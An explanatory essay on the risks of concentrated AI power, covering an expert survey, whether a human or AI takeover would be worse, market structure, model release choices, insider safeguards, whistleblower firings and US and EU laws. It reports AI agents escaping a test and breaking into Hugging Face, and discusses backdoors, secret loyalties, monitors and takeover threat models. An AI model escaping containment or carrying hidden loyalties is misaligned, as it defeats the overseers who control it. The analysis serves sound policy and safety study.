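A late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts gives little support to any firm ranking of AI's dangers. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from cyberattacks and weapons at 21%, from centralised power at 18% and from misaligned AI at about 17%, if companies and governments took no new precautions. The margins of error for the first two overlap heavily. The survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and its category for centralised power included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The answers are therefore much stronger evidence about serious harm within five years than about permanent dictatorship or extinction.

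### Whether rule by a few people would be better than rule by an AI

Whether human or AI takeover is the greater danger depends partly on what each ruler would do. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking an AI would be the less bad ruler, though he presents the piece as a rough note for discussion.

He first observes that the AI models of the time were more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour and monitor what it does, and sometimes what it thinks, far more closely than any society can monitor its members.

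But an average AI and an average person are the wrong pair to compare, because only some of either would seize power. Davidson is less certain about the values of future AI than about human ones, and this can reverse the result. Suppose moral character has a score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people. Let AI systems average 1, which is better, but with a standard deviation of 3. If everyone who scores below −2 seizes power, and the scores follow the usual bell curve, then

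average score of people who seize power ≈ −2.4

average score of AI systems that seize power ≈ −3.6

The typical AI is better than the typical person, but the AI that takes over is worse than the person who does.

Davidson doubts that a single score can settle the question. An AI that seizes power has clearly failed to accept human control, but its developers may still have taught it to care about human welfare. A person who seizes power is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, motives Davidson thinks are less likely in an AI. He concedes that a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat people.

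One of the two main objections LessWrong readers made to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* is that Davidson extrapolates from models that learned mostly to be pleasant in conversation. Developers also train models by rewarding success at tasks, and AI systems trained this way have often learned goals their designers did not intend. Davidson recognises in the note that such training could reward productivity more than kindness, and developers have since come to rely on it heavily.

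The other objection is that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction than people controlling AI are, because almost no competent person wants everybody dead. One reader answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he'd had AI that could replace anyone. Another replied that most of what people want, including admiration and obedience, involves other people, and that survivors of a terrible regime could still recover.

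The possibility of recovering from a human regime is a good reason to consider AI takeover worse in most cases. This reason is weaker if the ruler has made the regime permanent. Some readers also thought extinction would be better than rule by a person who would inflict extreme suffering.

This debate also affects whether preventing coups is worthwhile. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and the chance of an AI takeover without a coup is 20%. If a successful coup ended the competition to build AI and so removed that risk, the expected loss would fall from 20% of the future's value to 10%. This seems to imply that people worried about AI takeover should welcome a coup.

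The calculation leaves out the risk that a misaligned AI uses the coup to take power for itself. A plotter can't easily have people supervise the AI, because most people would oppose the plan. If the chance that the AI takes over is c, the expected loss from an attempted coup is

c + 0.1 × (1 − c)

The loss exceeds 20% whenever c is above about 11%, and it reaches 37% when c is 30%. So even someone who thinks a human dictator would be ten times better than a misaligned AI has reason to prevent coups, unless the plotter's AI is very likely to be trustworthy. A coup in one country might also leave its foreign competitors racing to build AI, in which case much of the original risk would remain.

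### Whether fewer providers are safer

A few large providers are easier for a government to inspect than hundreds of small ones, and they can afford better security. 80,000 Hours adds that a single developer would have no rival pushing it to neglect safety, and that terrorists would find it harder to get dangerous capabilities. But each provider in a concentrated market has more power to misuse.

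How these effects balance depends on the kind of harm. Suppose there are n providers of equal size, and each has a chance p of causing serious harm, through its own misuse or by letting a dangerous capability escape. Let H be the harm that a provider with the whole market could do. A provider with a share of 1/n does H × (1/n)^k, where k measures how strongly the harm depends on size. The total expected harm is

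n × p × H × (1/n)^k = p × H × n^(1−k)

- When k is 0, size makes no difference. Instructions for a pathogen are as deadly from a small provider as from a large one, so ten providers create ten times the danger of one.
- When k is 1, harm is proportional to size. If employees steal customers' conversations, the expected number of victims is the same with one provider or ten.
- When k is 2, a provider with a tenth of the market can do only a hundredth of the harm. Seizing power may be like this, since a plotter has to overcome everyone else. Ten providers then create a tenth of the danger.

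People who worry most about pathogens and people who worry most about coups can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree about market structure. The chance p may also rise with the number of providers, since small firms may have weaker security and rivals may rush their safety tests. If ten providers were each three times as likely to cause harm as a sole provider, the danger from pathogens would rise thirtyfold, but the danger of a coup would still fall to three-tenths of its former level.

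Publishing a model's weights spreads power further. Outside researchers can examine the model, and no executive has exclusive access to it. But anybody with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects that companies are centralising access in the name of safety, so that a handful of them decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, and explicitly rejects openness at all costs. A commons would give academics an independent place to study powerful models. Somebody would still have to decide who may use the most dangerous ones, but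 that person wouldn't have to work for a company that profits from the decision.

Moving control from companies to the state doesn't remove the problem of concentration. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### One capability under three kinds of release

Software flaws make a useful test case because both attackers and defenders want to find them. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer can keep it closed, share it with approved defenders or publish the weights. Suppose also that if the developer doesn't publish the weights, outside attackers get an equally good model after 180 days, which is close to how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity.

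How quickly defenders repair flaws depends on who can look for them. Suppose they fix two flaws a day if only the developer can use the model, five if approved organisations can use it too, and eight if everyone can. The table gives the danger in flaw-days, where one flaw-day is one flaw left unrepaired for one day.

| Release | Flaws left when outside attackers get the model | Flaw-days open to outside attackers | Flaw-days open only to the developer and approved users |
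|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 640 | 25,600 | 147,600 |
| Shared | 100 | 625 | 99,000 |
| Open | 1,000 | 62,500 | 0 |

Sharing leads to fewer flaw-days than secrecy in both columns, because more defenders repair more flaws before attackers catch up. Open release exposes far more flaws to criminals, but it leaves nobody with a supply of flaws that only they know about.

The choice between shared and open release then depends on how dangerous the approved users are. Let w be the danger of a flaw known only to them, compared with one that any outsider can find. Open release is better if

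625 + 99,000 × w > 62,500

which requires w to be above about 0.63. For most hospitals and banks, a flaw known only to Anthropic and its partners is surely much less dangerous than that. A foreign ministry that expects the US government to spy on it might disagree. Against closed release, open release is better once w exceeds 0.25, so secrecy requires more trust in the developer than sharing does.

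Shared access also creates more opportunities for leaks. If 50 organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. In the worst case, a leak on the first day, outside attackers would have 99,625 flaw-days to exploit. This is more than under open release, because the attackers would have the model while many defenders would not. On these assumptions, sharing protects better against outside attackers than secrecy does only if fewer than 29 organisations get access.

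If approved users reach the model through the provider's computers, the provider can close a stolen account, as Anthropic did after contractors misused their access to Mythos Preview. It can't revoke access once users have copies of the weights. The safest way to share a model therefore leaves the provider in control of access, which also lets it cut off users it dislikes.

The invented repair rates also matter a great deal. Owners of old routers and medical devices may never install a fix, in which case a head start doesn't help. Biological threats are even harder to defend against, because a vaccine takes months to develop and people then have to receive it, while a software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight. The case for withholding a model that can design pathogens is therefore much stronger, but it doesn't justify the same secrecy for every capability.

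### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Eight speakers reasoned that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so any danger to civilisation must come from human misuse. Seven argued that concentrated AI would let a few organisations or states control whole populations. The two views are compatible, but the first would fail if AI systems developed goals of their own. Experiments can help to settle whether they do, how quickly automated research could put one developer beyond its rivals' reach, and how soon defenders could repair the flaws a new model finds.

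Better evidence wouldn't settle every dispute, because people also disagree about values. 80,000 Hours considers a future in which a few people make all the important decisions but everyone else is richer than today's billionaires. Somebody who values comfort and safety above all might accept that future if it meant avoiding a pandemic or an AI takeover, but somebody who regards political freedom as valuable in itself would not, even if the rulers could somehow guarantee the wealth.

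People also differ over how much weight to give future generations. A dictatorship that lasted for thousands of years would mostly harm people not yet born, while a biological attack in the next decade would kill people alive now. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of each and still disagree about which is the larger danger.

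## Rules and safeguards that bind the providers themselves

Safeguards against misuse by providers are easiest to sort by whom they could stop. A control that stops a junior engineer may not stop the chief executive, who can order staff to switch it off. One that restrains the chief executive may fail against a government, which can change the law or take over the company.

### Stopping a lone employee

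An employee acting alone can do little if every change to a model, and every copy of its weights, needs a colleague's approval. This works best when few people have access and approvers check each request before approving it.

Tamper-evident logs of staff actions, protected by the same kind of hash chain as training records, make misuse harder to hide. If somebody changes a system prompt, the log records the account used, the time and the new text. But the log doesn't prevent the change, and an engineer who runs the logging system might pause it before making a change. The company therefore needs alarms for gaps in the log as well as for suspicious entries.

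Helpful-only models need tighter limits because they will assist with almost anything. A company can give each tester access for a few days, for one stated purpose, and keep filters running for every other subject. For example, a tester measuring a model's knowledge of viruses doesn't need its help with hacking, so the company can keep blocking that help.

| Safeguard | Who can switch it off | Main cost | Test or experience so far |
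|---|---|---|---|
| Shared approval | Colluding colleagues, or their boss | Slower work, especially in an emergency | Somebody got around xAI's review of prompt changes in May 2025 |
| Tamper-evident logs | Whoever runs the logging system | Reviewers' time, less privacy for staff | Hash chains are well understood, but spotting misuse depends on the reviewers |
| Limits on helpful-only models | Managers who grant exceptions | Slower safety testing | Contractors reached Mythos Preview without its biology filters in spring 2026 |
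| Security against executives | The board, the owners or a government | Slower decisions, more outsiders who could leak secrets | No well-known public test |

Banerjee and Aarne consider such defences underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will improve them enough. They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies' teams attack AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison frontier models. Such exercises could also test how far a participant gets with an ordinary employee's access or a forged order from an executive.

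OpenAI has tried something similar with software that monitors its AI agents. In July 2026, a group of its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later ran its new monitors on the records of the breach, and that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the breach when it ran the monitors, and a human insider may know what they look for.

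### Stopping an executive

To restrain an executive, a company needs at least one approver whom the executive can't dismiss. For example, an outside organisation could hold one of the cryptographic keys needed to copy the weights or install a new model. If it wrongly approved one harmful request in twenty, it would cut a determined executive's chance of success to a twentieth. But it could delay an urgent repair, and its staff would become targets for spies.

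Few internal teams have that kind of independence. The Next Web lists several safety teams that OpenAI has closed. In 2023 the company promised its Superalignment team 20% of its compute, but it dissolved the team in May 2024, after both team leaders left. It dissolved the AGI Readiness team that October. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which had existed for 16 months.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety (The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026)). Because companies reorganise often, none of these changes proves bad intent, but an executive who wanted to weaken an internal check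 could also present the change as an ordinary reorganisation.

### Whether a model's rules bind the company that wrote them

A company can also train its models to refuse to help with misuse, including its own. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate "societal, military, or economic control". Under a broader rule, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic". To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

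In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised not to let its models be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". The October 2026 rewrite organises the guidance around five values, including human agency, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI still writes the rules that rank above every other instruction.

These documents bind the models more than the companies. Anthropic's constitution applies to general-use Claude models, but the company also makes specialised models that don't fully fit it. The constitution tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if Anthropic behaves badly. Claude may refuse to take part, but it should not sabotage the work or escape. There is good reason for this, because a model that fought its developers whenever it judged them illegitimate would be very dangerous if it judged wrongly. However, an executive who controls training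 can therefore train Claude to stop refusing.

The executive still needs someone to do the retraining. Forethought recommends that AI systems doing AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. If AI systems did most of the engineering and all of them refused, the executive would have to find human engineers willing to help. A single helpful-only copy with access to the training code would defeat this safeguard, so it depends on the limits on such copies.

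Forethought also wants several independent groups to test whether models follow their rules. Testers can easily check whether a model refuses an openly described coup, but it is much harder to check whether it would recognise one divided into harmless-looking tasks. Training a model to be more suspicious would also make it refuse legitimate political and military work, and customers might go elsewhere. A supplier to the US military could lose even more, since the appeals court in Anthropic's case counted trained refusals as grounds for a blacklisting.

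### Employees who report their own company

Staff may notice misuse that outsiders can't see, but they risk their jobs if they report it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, and the case shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline.

The dispute began on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, of being the source. Its security team asked three of its researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI fired all three, according to the Wall Street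 Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described a breach that went beyond what the researchers had said in public. The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). It had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the firings. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

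The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that was investigating the Hugging Face breach with Greenblatt's help. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

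OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, since some insiders do steal them. But if the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed them for work it had assigned or approved. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.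 According to Constantin's description of their letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing.

State law protects only some reports of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits retaliation against "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on that list, so the bill would probably not protect messages to METR, though it might protect a warning to a superior.

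If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and share those reports with their officers and directors every quarter. The law exempts them from sharing a report with an officer or director accused in it, and this is one of the few provisions designed for misconduct by executives.

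*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections. One amendment removed contractors, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, although contractors may see a good deal of misuse. Employees outside the covered group can still rely on an older California law that protects reports of lawbreaking. New York's original act protected contractors too, but the final version has no whistleblower section (Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). Whistleblowing will also become a weaker safeguard if AI replaces the people who might do it.

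### What the laws require

The three US state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

| Law | When it applies | Internal use of models | Insider threats | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
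| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers assess catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries | Developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus an audit | As in California, plus an audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
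| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Mainly limited to models that a company puts on the EU market | General cybersecurity duty, and a voluntary code that mentions insiders | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

No state law in the table mentions hidden loyalties, and the EU Act has no specific rule on them. The state laws' definitions also leave out much of what a provider's leaders might do. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model that helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". An AI cyberattack that a chief executive personally supervised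 might therefore fall outside the definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same wording.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. All three laws require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, only if it was unauthorised and led to death or injury. If an engineer planted a backdoor and a colleague found it before anybody was hurt, the company would generally not have to tell the state. If the chief executive had ordered the backdoor, the company could argue that the change was authorised.

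These rules restrict governments even less. The state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a contract for "all lawful uses" could override some of its protections. The EU Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

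The laws make some of a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow it. If a framework included a commitment to check every model for secret loyalties before release, skipping the check would be a violation. The company could drop the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which would at least alert outsiders.

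From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent firm every year to check whether they have complied. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry them out. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

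The audit requirement is probably the law's most useful provision against misuse by insiders, because an auditor could find that one executive can override every control. But the auditor checks compliance and does not have to search the model for a backdoor. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Nobody knows yet how well the audits will work, since the first are more than a year away.

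The state fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, which is large enough to matter to a board.

The state laws may also not last. Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed 110–0 in the Illinois House and 52–5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so the state is unlikely to repeal it, but Congress could still override it.

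### Stopping a government

Most of these rules rely on the government to enforce them, so they do little when the government itself misuses AI. Forethought recommends that governments adopt rules for themselves. Government AI should not serve a political party's interests, and no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Legislatures should employ their own technical experts, because one that relies on the executive's engineers can't easily check their work.

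Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of having a secret loyalty in its systems, independently of the others. An army with one supplier has a 2% chance that all its AI is compromised. If it buys equally from five, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

but the chance that three or more are, which would give compromised systems a majority, falls to about 0.008%. Using several suppliers thus makes some compromise more likely and a general one much rarer. A minority could still be dangerous if the other systems did nothing during a coup, so the army would have to plan how they should respond.

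The suppliers may not be independent. Five defence contractors could all build on the same company's model or rent computers from the same cloud provider, which would in effect leave the army with one supplier. There may also be only two or three good enough models. Several systems cost more to test than one and may not work well together. Having several suppliers also doesn't protect against a president who can order all of them to make their systems obey the president alone. Preventing that requires a legal limit on who may command the systems, and officers or judges willing to enforce it.

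A single state-run AI project would remove the independence that makes having several suppliers useful. Forethought advises governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other dangers, and to build in protections against a coup if they go ahead. Supporters could reasonably answer that a single project might protect weights better and end a race between companies. The recent state laws would do little to control such a project. New York and Illinois define developers to include only nongovernmental people and organisations, so a project run directly by a government agency would fall outside both laws.

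### Stopping a dominant firm

A company that is far ahead of everyone else can hide a lot from outsiders. Forethought suggests that developers regularly share information about their models' capabilities, their rules and their use of compute, and that they give several independent bodies access to the most powerful models. A court, a legislature's research office and a rival company could then each use AI about as good as the developer's own.

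Evaluators have begun to get more access. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but not to information about model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research work inside the company in a pilot. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could publish, according to Hindustan Times.

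These arrangements are voluntary for the companies. An evaluator that publishes embarrassing findings may not be invited back, so it may soften its report to keep its access. A legal right to return would make evaluators more independent.

Sharing access to AI models protects against a dominant company only if outsiders get the same model as the company's own staff. A company could keep its newest model for itself and give everyone else one that was six months old. To notice this, outsiders would need to know how much compute the company uses and what it is training, which Forethought wants companies to disclose.

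### Whether a leader would simply remove the safeguards

A leader who wants power would want to abolish the safeguards that stand in the way, and might be able to. Forethought accepts that this could happen to many of its recommendations but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. A leader cannot unilaterally remove government oversight of a company, or terms of service that a supplier enforces through its own technology. A safeguard that imposes little burden and has a convincing public justification is also harder to abolish without explanation. Finally, some leaders might consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose, which safeguards could prevent.

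The attempt to remove them may also give the leader away. Suppose a chief executive has to disable five safeguards, and each time there is a 20% chance that somebody alerts the board or the authorities. The chance of at least one alert is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

This argument applies well to a plot that moves quickly. It is weaker if a provider removes its safeguards over several years, each for a plausible business reason, because no single step looks alarming. Using AI systems as staff could weaken it further, since a chief executive could have them disable a control without any other person knowing. Safeguards are therefore most reliable when removing them requires the consent of someone outside the organisation, such as a key-holder or a legislature.

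Forethought argues that leaders have their own reasons to want these protections. An executive or president who doesn't know who will control the most powerful AI in five years should prefer rules that prevent anyone from using it to seize power. Once a leader is confident of having the best AI, those rules are mainly an obstacle, so Forethought wants the rules in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.
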